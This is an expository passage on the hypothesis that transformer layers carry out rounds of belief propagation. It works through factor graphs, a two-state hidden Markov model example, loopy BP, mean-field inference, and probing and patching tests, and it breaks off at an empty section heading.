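# Belief propagation across layers as an account of in-context prediction in transformers

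## Belief propagation, hidden variables and transformer layers

Belief propagation (BP) is an algorithm for inferring unobserved quantities from observed ones. It works on a graph in which each node stands for one uncertain quantity. Neighbouring nodes exchange short numerical summaries, and after enough exchanges every node holds a probability distribution that accounts for all the evidence. Judea Pearl published a version for trees in 1982, in *Reverend Bayes on Inference Engines*. Other fields had invented close relatives of it. *Constructing Free Energy Approximations and Generalized Belief Propagation Algorithms* (Yedidia, Freeman and Weiss, 2004) lists the Kalman filter of signal processing, the decoders for several error-correcting codes and the transfer-matrix method of statistical mechanics.

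Transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, are stacks of layers. Each layer moves information between the positions of a sequence and then updates a vector at every position. Some researchers have proposed that a transformer predicts from its context by running something like belief propagation, with one layer for each round of message passing. Whether they are right depends on the details of the computation, because cruder procedures closely resemble belief propagation, and a network could predict well without using any of them.

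### Hidden variables and factor graphs

A hidden, or latent, variable is a quantity that shapes the data but never appears in it. For example, each word in a sentence has a part of speech that isn't written down. Tu uses this example in *Probabilistic Transformer* to introduce the graphs on which BP runs. In these graphs, one kind of table scores how well a tag such as "noun" suits its word, and another scores how readily one tag follows another.

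Such tables are the factors of a probability distribution. A factor takes a few variables and returns a non-negative number, higher for combinations that go well together. Multiplying all the factors and dividing by a constant Z, which makes the total come to one, gives the probability of a complete assignment of values. The factor graph is a drawing of this product, with a circle for every variable, a square for every factor, and a line wherever a variable appears in a factor. Yedidia and colleagues use a small example with four variables and three factors:

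$$p(x_1,x_2,x_3,x_4)=\frac{1}{Z}\,f_A(x_1,x_2)\,f_B(x_2,x_3,x_4)\,f_C(x_4)$$

Inference here means finding the marginal of a variable, which is its distribution after summing over every possible value of the other variables. An observation adds a factor that favours the values consistent with it. The sum can be very large. For a chain of 30 two-valued variables, the marginal of the last one takes 2^29 terms, about 537 million, for each of its two values.

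### The two updates

BP avoids the giant sum by passing two kinds of message along the lines of the factor graph. Write N(i) for the neighbours of node i, and read the backslash as "except". A variable i sends to a factor a the product of what its other factors have sent it:

$$n_{i\to a}(x_i)=\prod_{c\in N(i)\setminus a} m_{c\to i}(x_i)$$

A factor a sends to a variable i its own table, weighted by the messages from its other variables and summed over their values:

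$$m_{a\to i}(x_i)=\sum_{x_a\setminus x_i} f_a(x_a)\prod_{j\in N(a)\setminus i} n_{j\to a}(x_j)$$

These are the sum-product updates. Each message is a list of numbers, one for each value the variable can take, and only their ratios matter. All messages usually start at 1, which expresses no preference. The belief at a variable is the product of everything that arrives there, rescaled to sum to one:

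$$b_i(x_i)\propto\prod_{a\in N(i)} m_{a\to i}(x_i)$$

When every factor joins only two variables, the variable-to-factor and factor-to-variable updates can be combined into one. To send a message to a neighbor, a variable multiplies together the messages from all its other neighbors, then multiplies the result by the table for the factor linking the two variables and sums over its own values. In one round, every node updates its messages once.

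The belief at the first variable of the example shows why this gives the right answer on a tree. That belief is the message from A, which is the sum over x₂ of f_A(x₁,x₂) times the message from variable 2 to A. Variable 2 has only one other neighbour, B, so it forwards B's message, which is the sum over x₃ and x₄ of f_B(x₂,x₃,x₄) times the messages from variables 3 and 4. Variable 3 has no other neighbour and sends 1; variable 4 forwards f_C(x₄). Substituting these messages shows that the belief is proportional to the sum over x₂, x₃ and x₄ of f_A f_B f_C, which is the marginal by definition. BP only applies the rule ab + ac = a(b + c) repeatedly, so that each sum runs over as few variables as possible. Each message contains the finished sum for the whole branch behind it. On a tree, the branches behind two different neighbours have nothing in common, so multiplying their messages counts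 every piece of evidence exactly once.

In belief propagation on a tree, evidence moves one link per round, so the messages stop changing once the number of rounds reaches the tree's diameter, the length of its longest path. Pearl gives the diameter as the time his scheme needs, and *Accuracy Bounds for Belief Propagation* (Ihler, 2012) states the same limit. In a balanced binary tree with 16 leaves, a leaf is four links from the root and eight from the leaves on the far side, so the root's belief is exact after four rounds and every belief is exact after eight. After k rounds, each node has the belief computed from the part of the tree within k links of it. *Belief Propagation Converges to Gaussian Distributions in Sparsely-Connected Factor Graphs* (Yates, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a schedule that uses fewer messages, sending them once from the leaves to the root and once back.

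### A hidden Markov model worked by hand

A hidden Markov model (HMM) has a hidden state that changes at random from step to step and emits a visible symbol at each step. Its factor graph is a chain of states with one observation attached to each. This graph is a tree, so belief propagation is exact on it.

A hidden variable has two states, 1 and 2, which are equally likely at the start. At each step it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. It emits the symbol with the same number as its state with probability 0.8 and the other symbol with probability 0.2. Suppose the first two symbols are both 1.

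After the first symbol, state 1 has weight 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and state 2 has weight 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the belief in state 1 is 0.8. The state may then switch, so before the second symbol arrives, the belief in state 1 is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The second symbol changes the weights to 0.74 × 0.8 = 0.592 and 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.052, and the belief rises to 0.592/0.644 = 0.919. Applying the transition again gives a belief of 0.835 in state 1 for the third step. From the emission table, the probability that the third symbol matches the first two is then 0.835 × 0.8 + 0.165 × 0.2 = 0.701.

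This procedure is the forward recursion. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, write it for any number of states. Let T_ij be the probability of moving from state i to state j, E_j(y) the probability that state j emits symbol y, and b_t(j) the belief in state j once the symbol at step t, y_t, has arrived. Then

$$b_t(j)\propto E_j(y_t)\sum_i b_{t-1}(i)\,T_{ij}$$

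and the probability that the next symbol will be y is

$$\sum_j E_j(y)\sum_i b_t(i)\,T_{ij}$$

The sum over i in the first formula is the message from a transition factor, and multiplying by E brings in the message from the observation. The forward recursion is therefore BP run in one direction along the chain. Prediction needs only this direction, because states whose symbols have not yet arrived send back a constant, which changes nothing. Inferring an earlier state also requires backward messages. In the example, the second symbol also raises the belief that the first state was 1 from 0.8 to 0.919.

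A finite-window predictor uses only the last n symbols and keeps no running belief. With n = 1, it would start afresh from the second symbol and predict another 1 with probability 0.644, compared with 0.701 when a running belief is kept. The gap here is 0.057, and an experiment must resolve gaps of about that size to tell the two procedures apart by their outputs.

### Why a message leaves out what its recipient sent

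The algorithm fails without the exclusions in the update formulas, written "\a" and "\i". Pearl began from the difficulty they address. If a stronger belief in a hypothesis raises the expectation of some evidence, and a stronger expectation of that evidence raises the belief in the hypothesis, two communicating processors could keep raising each other's values without end.

A two-variable example shows why a message should leave out what came from its recipient. Suppose the variables agree with probability 0.9. The first has evidence that puts it in state 1 with probability 0.8, and the second has no evidence of its own. The first variable's message gives the second a belief of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, which is correct. If the second sends this whole belief back, the same table turns it into 0.74 × 0.9 + 0.26 × 0.1 = 0.692. Combining that with the first variable's evidence gives (0.8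 × 0.692)/(0.8 × 0.692 + 0.2 × 0.308), or about 0.90. The belief has risen from 0.8 to 0.90 without any new evidence. Another exchange raises it to 0.925, and it settles near 0.933. Under the proper rule, the second variable leaves out what came from the first and, having no evidence of its own, sends a constant, so the first stays at 0.8. In Pearl's version, a parent node does send its whole belief to its children, but each child divides out its own last contribution before using it, which is equivalent.

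Mean-field inference, an older relative of BP from physics, has no such exclusion. It approximates the joint distribution by one in which all the variables are independent, and looks for the independent distribution closest to the true one. ("Closest" here refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.) In practice one cycles through the variables and recomputes each from the current beliefs of its neighbours. For variables joined in pairs, with g_i for the evidence at variable i, f_ij for the table on a link and q for the beliefs, the update is

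$$q_i(x_i)\propto g_i(x_i)\,\exp\Big(\sum_{j\in N(i)}\sum_{x_j}q_j(x_j)\log f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)\Big)$$

The mean field sum runs over all the neighbours and uses their full beliefs, including the part that came from variable i. On the same pair of variables, the first belief starts at 0.8, rises to 0.934 after one exchange and settles at 0.955, while the second settles at 0.881, although its correct value is 0.74. Riegler, Kirkelund and colleagues (2011), in *Merging Belief Propagation and the Mean Field Approximation*, credit mean field with simple updates and with an implementation that always converges, which BP lacks. But mean field and BP are different algorithms that give different answers even on a graph of two nodes, so evidence that a network runs one is not evidence that it runs the other.

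### Graphs with loops

The exclusion rule stops a message from going straight back where it came from. It cannot stop one from going round. Add a third variable to the pair, again without evidence, and link all three to one another in a triangle with the same 0.9 tables. The true marginal of the first variable is still 0.8, since the other two favour neither state. For two rounds BP agrees. In the third, the first variable's own evidence arrives back from both sides, and its belief jumps to 0.934. It settles at 0.959. (Mean-field inference does worse, ending at 0.997.)

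Ihler describes this as over-counting of information, and notes that it makes the beliefs overconfident where neighbours tend to agree, as they do here. The effect can be described exactly using a tree whose root is one node of the loopy graph. Its branches follow every walk from that node that never doubles straight back, with a new copy of a node each time a walk reaches it. Running n rounds of BP on the loopy graph ("loopy BP") gives the root the same belief as exact inference on this tree cut off at depth n. Loopy BP therefore solves a related problem exactly, and how useful its answer is for the original graph depends on how strongly the distant copies affect the root.

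BP loses most of its guarantees when the graph has loops. The messages may never converge, they may have several fixed points, and none of these need give the true marginals. Yedidia and colleagues provided much of the reason for using BP anyway by showing that its fixed points are exactly the stationary points of the Bethe free energy, which physicists had long used as a tractable stand-in for the divergence between a guessed distribution and the true one. Riegler and colleagues expect good approximations where the graph has no short loops. When each link joins two variables, the shortest possible loop is a triangle.

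Loopy BP often works well in practice, but not always. It decodes turbo codes, a family of error-correcting codes, at close to the theoretical limit. In *Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference*, Murphy, Weiss and Jordan (2013) tested whether this success was specific to codes by comparing the algorithm's beliefs with exact marginals on four kinds of network. The beliefs often converged, and when they did, they were close to the exact marginals. On one real-world network, QMR, the beliefs oscillated and had no obvious relation to the exact marginals, and simple measures to damp the oscillation led to wrong results.

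### What a transformer layer does

A transformer first turns each symbol of its input, or token, into a vector and supplies information about the token's position. Each block in the network then takes the vector at each position as input and adds its output to that vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. The transformer that Agarwal and colleagues trained on HMMs is small by current standards, with nine layers and 256 entries in the vector at each position.

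A layer has two blocks. The first is attention, the only part of the network that carries information from one position to another. From the vector at each position the layer computes a query, a key and a value, each by multiplication with a matrix learned in training. The weight that position i gives to position j depends on how well i's query matches j's key:

$$w_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{l}\exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt d)}$$

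where d is the length of the key vectors. The weights are positive and sum to one, so the result, the sum over j of w_ij times the value v_j, is a weighted average of values from across the sequence. A layer computes several such averages side by side, with different matrices (these are its "heads"), combines them, and adds the outcome to the residual stream. The second block is a small feed-forward network. It transforms the vector at each position separately, without reference to any other, and adds its output too. Most designs also rescale the vectors before or after each block. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at a position into a probability for every possible symbol.

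In an encoder, attention at each position can draw on the whole sequence. The usual training task is to fill in hidden symbols. Evidence from both sides helps with this, as it does in BP with messages in both directions. In a decoder, attention at each position can draw only on that position and earlier ones, and the task is to predict the next symbol, as in the forward recursion. Today's chat models are decoders.

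Transformer layers resemble rounds of message passing. Tu points out that an iterative method such as mean-field inference or loopy BP computes a vector for each variable from the vectors of the previous iteration, always along the same graph, so one can unfold the iterations into the layers of a neural network. But a transformer keeps one vector per position, while BP keeps a separate message for each link and direction, which lets a node leave out of each message what the recipient sent it.

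### What training rewards

Networks of this kind train on cross-entropy. Whenever the network assigns probability q to the symbol that actually comes next, it incurs a loss of −log q, and training adjusts the weights to make the average loss small. It takes only a few lines to find the output that minimises this loss. Fix a context c, let p(y | c) be the true probability that y follows it, and let q(y | c) be the network's prediction. The average loss is

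$$-\sum_y p(y\mid c)\log q(y\mid c)=H(p)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of the true distribution, which no choice of q can alter. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. The best possible prediction is therefore p(y | c) itself. If a hidden variable z shaped the data, the rules of probability expand this into

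$$p(y\mid c)=\sum_z p(y\mid z,c)\,p(z\mid c)$$

The Bayesian posterior predictive distribution is the average of the predictions for each value of z, weighted by the posterior probability of that value given the context. In the two-state HMM, this is the 0.701 computed by the forward recursion. A network that outputs 0.701 there has an average loss of 0.880 bits, while one that outputs 0.8 has an average loss of 0.919 bits.

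The argument does not involve attention or layers. Agarwal and colleagues prove a version of it that holds for unlimited data and capacity. They call the result architecture-agnostic and say it does not settle whether a given architecture can represent or learn the optimal function. They also say that their claim of exact Bayesian inference concerns the function from input to output.

When a trained transformer's predictions match those of exact BP, the match shows that training succeeded, but it is weak evidence of how the network computes them. Summing over all eight hidden-state sequences possible in the first three steps would also give 0.701, as would a lookup table with an entry for each of the four possible two-symbol contexts. The table becomes impractical as contexts grow (twenty two-valued symbols need over a million entries), but other exact methods do not, and they all give the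 same output. Telling them apart requires looking at the network's intermediate computations.

### Probes and activation patching

A probe is a small model, often linear, trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's internal activations. To look for beliefs in a network trained on the HMM above, one would run the network on many sequences, record the residual stream at some layer, compute the correct belief at every position with the forward recursion, and fit a linear map from the recorded activations to these beliefs. If the map predicts the belief accurately on held-out sequences, the belief is linearly readable at that layer.

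That can mean less than it seems to. Write s₁ and s₂ for the first two symbols, each counted as +1 when the symbol is 1 and −1 when it is 2. The exact belief in state 1 after both is

$$0.5+0.168\,s_1+0.252\,s_2$$

for all four combinations, apart from rounding. A linear probe would thus recover the belief perfectly from a network that had merely copied the two symbols into its residual stream and inferred nothing. The coincidence ends with the third symbol, after which no weighted sum of the symbols is exact. The general point survives, though: the probe may be doing part of the calculation itself, and more flexible probes can do more of it. Researchers therefore fit the same probe to the raw input, or to a network with random weights, and ask how much better the trained network does.

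A network may compute a quantity without using it to produce its output, because the residual stream can hold more information than later blocks read. Suppose the network that copies both symbols has later layers that read only the second one. After two 1s, the probe would still recover the belief of 0.919, but the network would predict another 1 with probability 0.644, as the finite-window predictor does.

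Activation patching replaces some of a network's activations to test whether the network uses the information in them. For example, we can run the network on the symbols 1, 1 and then on 2, 2, saving the activations from the second run. We then repeat the first run, but overwrite the activations at a chosen layer and position with the saved ones. The exact probability that the next symbol is 1 is 0.701 for the first input and 0.299 for the second. If patching moves the network's prediction from 0.701 towards 0.299, the output depends on information in the patched activations.

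What a patch shows depends on how narrow it is. Replacing the entire vector at the last position after the last layer always transfers the prediction, whatever algorithm produced it. A more informative test changes only the component along the direction that the probe found, then compares the new output with the one that the altered belief implies. If the output doesn't change, the network probably wasn't using the belief that the probe read, although a network that keeps a second copy elsewhere can produce the same result. A large patch may also push the activations into a region that no real input reaches, where the network's behaviour is a poor guide to how it normally works.

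## What the hypothesis claims and what it predicts

### The strict form

The strict form of the hypothesis claims that each layer of a trained transformer carries out one round of belief propagation, and that the graph it uses matches the structure of the process that generates the data. This graph is a chain for a hidden Markov model and a tree for a sentence built from nested phrases.

Coppola (2026), in *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, makes the first claim outright for transformers whose feed-forward blocks use the sigmoid function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Coppola argues that such a network with L layers runs L rounds of weighted loopy BP with any weights, trained or random, because the weights themselves define the graph. But a random network predicts badly, and if it runs BP too, its graph is unrelated to its data. The theorem therefore can't by itself explain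 why a trained network predicts well, since that also requires training to have produced the right graph.

Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, come closer to defending both claims. They generate synthetic sentences from a tree of fixed shape, in which a rule replaces the top symbol with a short string of symbols, further rules replace each of those with another string, and so on for L levels. They use BP on this tree to derive what each layer of an ideal decoder should contain. Passing messages up the tree from the words already seen and then down towards the next word takes 2L − 1 layers. With four levels, that is three layers up and four down, because the top rule links the root's children directly and the root needs no message. Each layer computes only the messages whose inputs are ready, whereas a full round of BP updates every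 node. The finished messages appear in the same order either way.

### Looser forms

A single layer might do the work of several rounds. For trees of known shape, Doshi and colleagues describe a shortcut from Zhou, Wang and Yang in which the last layer performs the whole downward pass at once, so L + 1 layers are enough. Conversely, *Transformer-Based Masked Diffusion Models Provably Learn Distributions with Latent Structure* (2026) constructs a transformer that uses several blocks for each level of the tree.

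Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) argue for a rearranged schedule in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*. On a tree with ℓ levels, BP needs about 2ℓ steps to go up and down, but their encoders have only ℓ layers. They show that ℓ layers can be enough if the network prepares the downward messages during the upward pass, before anything has arrived from the top. This takes extra memory, because each position must store a table of q² numbers besides its messages, where q is the number of possible symbols. With four symbols and four levels, the vector at each position needs 28 entries in total, and the networks they trained had 128.

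When the tree varies from sentence to sentence, the counterpart of BP is the inside-outside algorithm, which scores every possible phrase from the bottom up (inside) and then brings in the surrounding context from the top down (outside). *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) argues that trained decoders use the first half of their layers for the inside pass and the second half for the outside pass. This account keeps the order of the algorithm but drops the idea of a fixed number of layers per round.

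Other authors keep one iteration per layer but don't require the messages to match BP's exactly. In *Probabilistic Transformer*, Wu and Tu derive a close relative of the transformer from mean-field inference, in which positions exchange whole beliefs. In *Neural Expectation-Maximization and Meta-Models*, Fu (2026) interprets a layer as one approximate iteration of max-product loopy BP, a variant that replaces the sums in the updates with maxima to find the most probable values. Fu also uses the attention weights to infer the graph from the input. Ordinary BP takes the factor tables as given, so Fu adds expectation–maximisation, a method that alternates between inferring hidden variables and re-estimating parameters.

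In its loosest form, the hypothesis is only that a network holds a belief about a hidden variable and refines it with depth. Agarwal and colleagues describe their networks this way, with early layers setting up the possible hypotheses and later ones narrowing them down. For examples that share one hidden variable, *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) similarly describes L rounds of interaction that compress the context into a single vector, which the network then uses for its prediction. This form of the hypothesis is hard to refute because almost any deep network that predicts well and improves gradually from layer to layer would fit it.

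### Four levels of evidence

The weakest evidence for any of these forms is a proof that the architecture can represent the algorithm, made by constructing weights with which a transformer would run it. Such a proof answers the objection that attention is unsuited to message passing, but transformers can represent many algorithms. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives constructions for three other ways of predicting an HMM's next symbol, and training need not find any of them.

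A match between the network's outputs and those of BP is better evidence, especially on inputs unlike the training data. For example, one could give a network trained on the earlier two-state HMM, which keeps its state with probability 0.9, the sequence 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on for twenty steps. Such a sequence almost never occurs in training, so the training loss hardly constrains the network's prediction. BP with the HMM's tables gives a probability of 0.589 that the last symbol will repeat, even though the symbols have alternated throughout. A network that also outputs 0.589 shares an error peculiar to this kind of inference. Garnier-Brun and colleagues similarly tested their networks on random sequences.

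The finding that the layers hold the algorithm's intermediate results in the right order is stronger still. It requires a probe to recover specific messages at specific depths, not just the final belief somewhere in the network.

The strongest evidence comes from changing an intermediate result and checking that the prediction changes by the amount the algorithm implies. This test is needed even when a probe can read the intermediate result, because later computation may not use it. Dai and colleagues found information in the early layers of pretrained language models that a probe could read but that later computation bypassed.

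### What the strict form predicts

If messages travel along the graph, attention should follow its edges. In an HMM, each hidden state is naturally represented at the position of its symbol, so every layer should attend from each position to the one just before it and, in an encoder, also to the one just after it. The inner nodes of a tree have no position of their own, so the network must store their messages at the leaves, but the hypothesis doesn't specify which ones. In Garnier-Brun and colleagues' construction, every leaf stores the message for its own ancestor, and attention joins sibling leaves first, then neighbouring pairs, then blocks of four.

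Layer t should hold the messages of round t. Suppose the two-state HMM has emitted four 1s. After one round, the belief at the last position reflects only the last symbol; after two rounds, it reflects the last two, and so on. Predictions decoded from layers 1 to 4 should therefore give another 1 probabilities of 0.644, 0.701, 0.717 and 0.722, respectively. Old messages may remain, because each layer adds to the residual stream and need not erase what is already there. Doshi and colleagues matched their trained networks better when they halved the strength of used messages at each layer than when they deleted them at once. The order in which messages first become readable is therefore a fairer test than the order in which they disappear.

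A network with too few layers should behave like BP stopped early. On a chain, however, a decoder that runs k rounds makes the same prediction as the best predictor with a window of k symbols, at least when the hidden states are equally likely beforehand, as they are here. The two differ only inside the network, where BP widens the window by one symbol per layer. A network may also predict poorly because it had too little training data to learn the upper rules of a tree, even if it has enough layers. Doshi and colleagues model this case by running every step of BP with uninformative tables for the unknown levels. Poor predictions alone therefore don't show that a network had too few layers.

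If a network has more layers than BP needs rounds, strict BP would finish early and leave the extra layers unused. Doshi and colleagues found instead that their networks spread the computation across all the available layers, which departs from the strict rule of one round per layer.

A decoder can pass messages only from past to future. A second 1 raises the exact belief that the first state was 1 from 0.8 to 0.919, but a decoder cannot write the new value at the first position. A probe there should find 0.8 at every layer, though a later position could hold the revised belief. On a chain, this restriction also removes the need for BP's most distinctive feature, the rule that a message to a neighbor excludes what that neighbor sent. A position never receives anything from its successor, so it can send its successor its whole belief. Testing whether a network follows the exclusion rule therefore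 requires an encoder or a graph with branches.

### Depth against distance

The boldest prediction is that a network's depth limits how far evidence can travel. In the strict form of the hypothesis, each layer performs one round of belief propagation, which moves evidence by one edge, so the first symbol of a 50-step chain affects the belief at the last step only after about 50 layers. Attention has no such limit, since any position can attend to any earlier one in a single layer. A shallow network that correctly uses distant evidence would therefore count against the strict form, even if its predictions were perfectly Bayesian.

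Chains in which the effect of old evidence fades quickly can't provide this test. In the two-state HMM, each transition multiplies a difference in belief by 0.8, so without further evidence only about 0.00002 of it survives 49 transitions. A network with far fewer than 50 layers would therefore look exact. The nine-layer network of Agarwal and colleagues tracked the posterior over 20 symbols, but their HMMs had randomly drawn transition tables, which tend to make old evidence fade quickly, so the result does little to show whether evidence moved one edge at a time.

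The required depth also depends on which graph is used. If the hidden state never changes, a star with one hidden variable at the centre and all the symbols around it can describe the same data as the chain. On the star, one round of message passing brings the information from every symbol to the hidden variable. The strict form of the hypothesis therefore predicts a definite depth only if the graph is specified.

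Even a chain that doesn't reduce to a star has a faster exact method. Each step of the forward recursion multiplies the belief by a matrix and rescales it, and the product of these matrices is the same however they are grouped. Multiplying neighbouring matrices in pairs, then multiplying the results in pairs, and so on, reduces 50 matrices to one in six rounds. A network using this method would hold matrices that summarize longer and longer stretches of the sequence, whereas a network running strict BP would hold beliefs.

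*On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs* (2024) found empirically that a constant number of layers was enough for random HMMs at every sequence length, while the minimum for more structured HMMs grew roughly with the logarithm of the length. Constant depth is expected for chains that forget. Logarithmic growth is too slow if messages move one edge per layer, and it fits the pairwise method much better.

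### Rival accounts

Dai and colleagues distinguish two versions of the finite-window account. The linear version adds up a separate contribution from each of the last n symbols, while the non-linear version has a feature for every possible combination of those symbols. They found a finite-window predictor in a small transformer trained on a single HMM.

Gradient-descent accounts start from a difficulty for BP, which needs factor tables that the model may not have. A network trained on one HMM can store that HMM's tables in its weights, but a language model that meets a new HMM in its prompt cannot have the tables in advance. It could instead treat the prompt as a training set, with each stretch of n symbols as an example and the next symbol as its label. Its layers would then take gradient-descent steps on a regression fitted to those examples. Dai and colleagues also consider spectral methods,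 which estimate the frequencies of single symbols, pairs and triples and build a recursive update from them. These methods are closer to BP because they also carry a state forwards.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) argue in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* that attention computes a belief in one parallel step by adding a separate correction for each earlier symbol. After two 1s in the two-state HMM, the corrections are 0.3 for the latest symbol and 0.24 for the one before. Adding them to the initial belief of 0.5 gives 1.04, which can't be a probability, so the feed-forward block has to turn the sum into the proper belief of 0.919.

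| Account | Where attention goes | Depth needed | What the layers contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict BP | Neighbours on the graph | One layer per edge | Messages, in order of rounds |
| Finite window | The last n positions | As little as one layer | Recent symbols or their combinations |
| Gradient descent on the context | Earlier stretches and the symbols that followed | Grows with the number of descent steps | A predictor fitted to this context |
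| One parallel step | All earlier positions, less with distance | One layer | A sum of separate corrections |

### Why matching outputs cannot decide

Cross-entropy training rewards the Bayesian prediction however the network computes it, so as predictors improve, their outputs converge. In the example with four 1s, a window of three symbols gives 0.717 and the full recursion gives 0.722. An experimenter who measures outputs to within 0.01 can't tell them apart, and a longer window narrows the gap further. A regression fitted to a long enough context gives nearly the same number. Two exact methods agree on every input, so outputs can't distinguish them. Outputs can still rule out poor algorithms, and they best separate good approximations on short contexts, unusual inputs and processes where distant symbols still affect the prediction.

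An intervention can distinguish between accounts that predict the same outputs. For example, a researcher could give a two-layer network the symbols 1, 1 and, after the first layer, change the belief stored at the first position from 0.8 to 0.2. Under strict BP, the second layer still has to pass that belief on, so the predicted probability of another 1 should fall from 0.701 to 0.540, the value for the sequence 2, 1. If the network had already combined both symbols in one parallel step, the change would come too late to affect the prediction, which would stay at 0.701. A network that used only the last symbol would predict 0.644 both before and after the change.

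## Mathematical derivations that equate a layer with a round of message passing

In each layer of a graph neural network, every node receives a vector from each of its neighbours, adds these vectors up and uses the total to update its own. Joshi (2025) points out in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* that a transformer layer has this form if the tokens are the nodes and every token is linked to every other. Token i receives token j's value vector multiplied by the attention weight, and the feed-forward block updates token i's vector.

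So a transformer layer is a round of message passing in a sense that hardly anyone would dispute, but a "message" is whatever vector training produces. It need not describe a probability or leave out what its recipient sent. The prediction about depth also no longer follows, because every token on Joshi's graph is one link from every other.

The hypothesis also requires that the vectors represent beliefs about hidden variables and that the updates be those of an inference algorithm on a definite model. Wu and Tu, Fu, and Coppola have each tried to show this, using different algorithms and very different assumptions.

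### Mean-field inference over labels and heads

Wu and Tu begin with a model of syntax. Each word i in a sentence has a hidden label Z_i, which takes one of d values, and a hidden head H_i, the position of the word it depends on grammatically. In "red car", the head of "red" is the position of "car". The model is a conditional random field, a factor graph whose tables depend on the observed input.

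One kind of factor scores each label against the word itself, with S_i(a) as the score of label a for word i. The other kind joins a head variable to two labels:

$$\phi(H_i,Z_i,Z_j)=\begin{cases}\exp(T_{Z_i,Z_j}) & \text{if } H_i=j\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Two words' labels therefore affect each other only when one word is the head of the other. A word can have several head variables, each with its own table T, and these variables correspond to the heads of an attention block. One head variable is enough to follow the derivation. The model doesn't require the links to form a tree, which keeps inference simple but allows two words to be each other's head.

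Wu and Tu run mean-field inference on this graph, so nodes exchange whole beliefs and the exclusion rule of BP is absent from the start. Let q_i(a) be the belief that word i has label a, and let w_ij be the belief that word j is its head. The updates are

$$w_{ij}\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{a,b}q_i(a)\,T_{ab}\,q_j(b)\Big),\qquad j\neq i$$

$$q_i(a)\propto\exp\Big(S_i(a)+\sum_{j\neq i}\sum_b\big[w_{ij}T_{ab}+w_{ji}T_{ba}\big]\,q_j(b)\Big)$$

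Both are instances of the general mean-field rule. If all the variables update at once, the first round uses uniform beliefs about the heads, and the words come out almost identical. Wu and Tu therefore update the heads first and then the labels, just as an attention layer computes its weights before it uses them.

These formulas take the form of attention when the table is a product of two thinner matrices, T = UVᵀ. The exponent in the first update becomes (Uᵀq_i)·(Vᵀq_j), the dot product of a query and a key, and normalising over j gives the softmax. The term with w_ij in the second update becomes U Σ_j w_ij (Vᵀq_j), where the sum is a weighted average of value vectors and U is the output matrix that maps it back to the original space.

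The term with w_ji, which brings in evidence from the words that take word i as their head, has no counterpart in attention. Wu and Tu remove it by assuming that the table T is symmetric and concluding that w_ij = w_ji, which would make the two terms equal and leave ordinary attention with a factor of 2. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a symmetric table makes the scores symmetric, but each word then normalises its scores over its own candidates, so w_ij and w_ji can still differ.

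A three-word sentence shows the difference. Suppose there are two labels, and T is 2 for matching labels and 0 otherwise. The first two words each have label 1 with probability 0.9, and the third is equally likely to have either label. The score is 1.64 between the first two words and 1 between the third word and either of the others. The first word gives the third a weight of 0.345, while the third gives the first a weight of 0.5. The true mean-field update raises the third word's belief in label 1 to 0.937. The symmetric shortcut gives 0.961, and attention without the extra term or the factor of 2 gives 0.832. These numbers are close, but attention matches mean-field inference only approximately, even under the assumption that is supposed to make the match exact.

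The two architectures differ in other ways too.

| | Wu and Tu's model | Standard transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Vector at each position | Probabilities of the d labels | Numbers of any size and sign |
| Matrices in attention | One for queries and output, one for keys and values | Four separate matrices |
| A word's own position | Excluded, since no word is its own head | Included |
| Original word | Its scores S enter afresh at every iteration | Its vector travels along the residual stream |
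| Rescaling | Softmax over the labels | Layer normalisation |
| Successive layers | The same tables every time | New weights in every layer |
| Feed-forward block | None in the basic model | One in every layer |

Some of these gaps can be narrowed. Averaging each label's new message with its previous one, a common technique called damping, has an effect that resembles a residual connection. For the feed-forward block, Wu and Tu add a set of global topics, from which each word picks one. This adds the term softmax(xBᵀ)B to the update, where x is the word's belief vector and B is a matrix of scores. Like a feed-forward block, this term consists of two linear maps with a non-linear function between them, but the second map must be the transpose of the first, and the term is computed alongside attention instead of after it. Tu compares this arrangement to the language model GPT-J-6B, which runs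 its attention and feed-forward blocks in parallel. Adding the topics brought no significant improvement in Wu and Tu's tests.

The row on successive layers matters most for the hypothesis. An inference algorithm repeats the same update on the same graph until the beliefs converge. In a standard transformer, every layer has its own weights, so if each layer is a round of inference, each round uses different tables. A few designs, such as the Universal Transformer and ALBERT, share weights between layers, so the derivation fits them better.

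Wu and Tu also trained their model and compared it with ordinary transformers on small datasets, mostly of 10,000 to 60,000 sentences. For most tasks it needed between a fifth and a half as many parameters. It scored 75.5 against the transformer's 74.0 at finding names in news text, and 84.6% against 82.1% on a test of generalising to new sentence structures. It did worse at filling in masked words, with a perplexity (a measure of uncertainty about the correct word, where lower is better) of 62.9 against 58.4 on one corpus and 123.2 against 101.9 on another. It fell well behind on larger datasets, and Wu and Tu suspect that the missing feed-forward block is one cause.

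These results show that a network forced to do mean-field inference can learn something about language. They don't show that an ordinary transformer does the same inference, and Wu and Tu warn against reading their model that way. For example, their derivation uses the same matrix for keys and values, but imposing this on a standard transformer may hurt its performance on some tasks. If so, the transformer presumably uses its separate matrices to compute something the derivation doesn't allow. Even if a transformer matched the derivation exactly, it would be doing mean-field inference, which would count against the strict BP hypothesis.

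### An extension to time series

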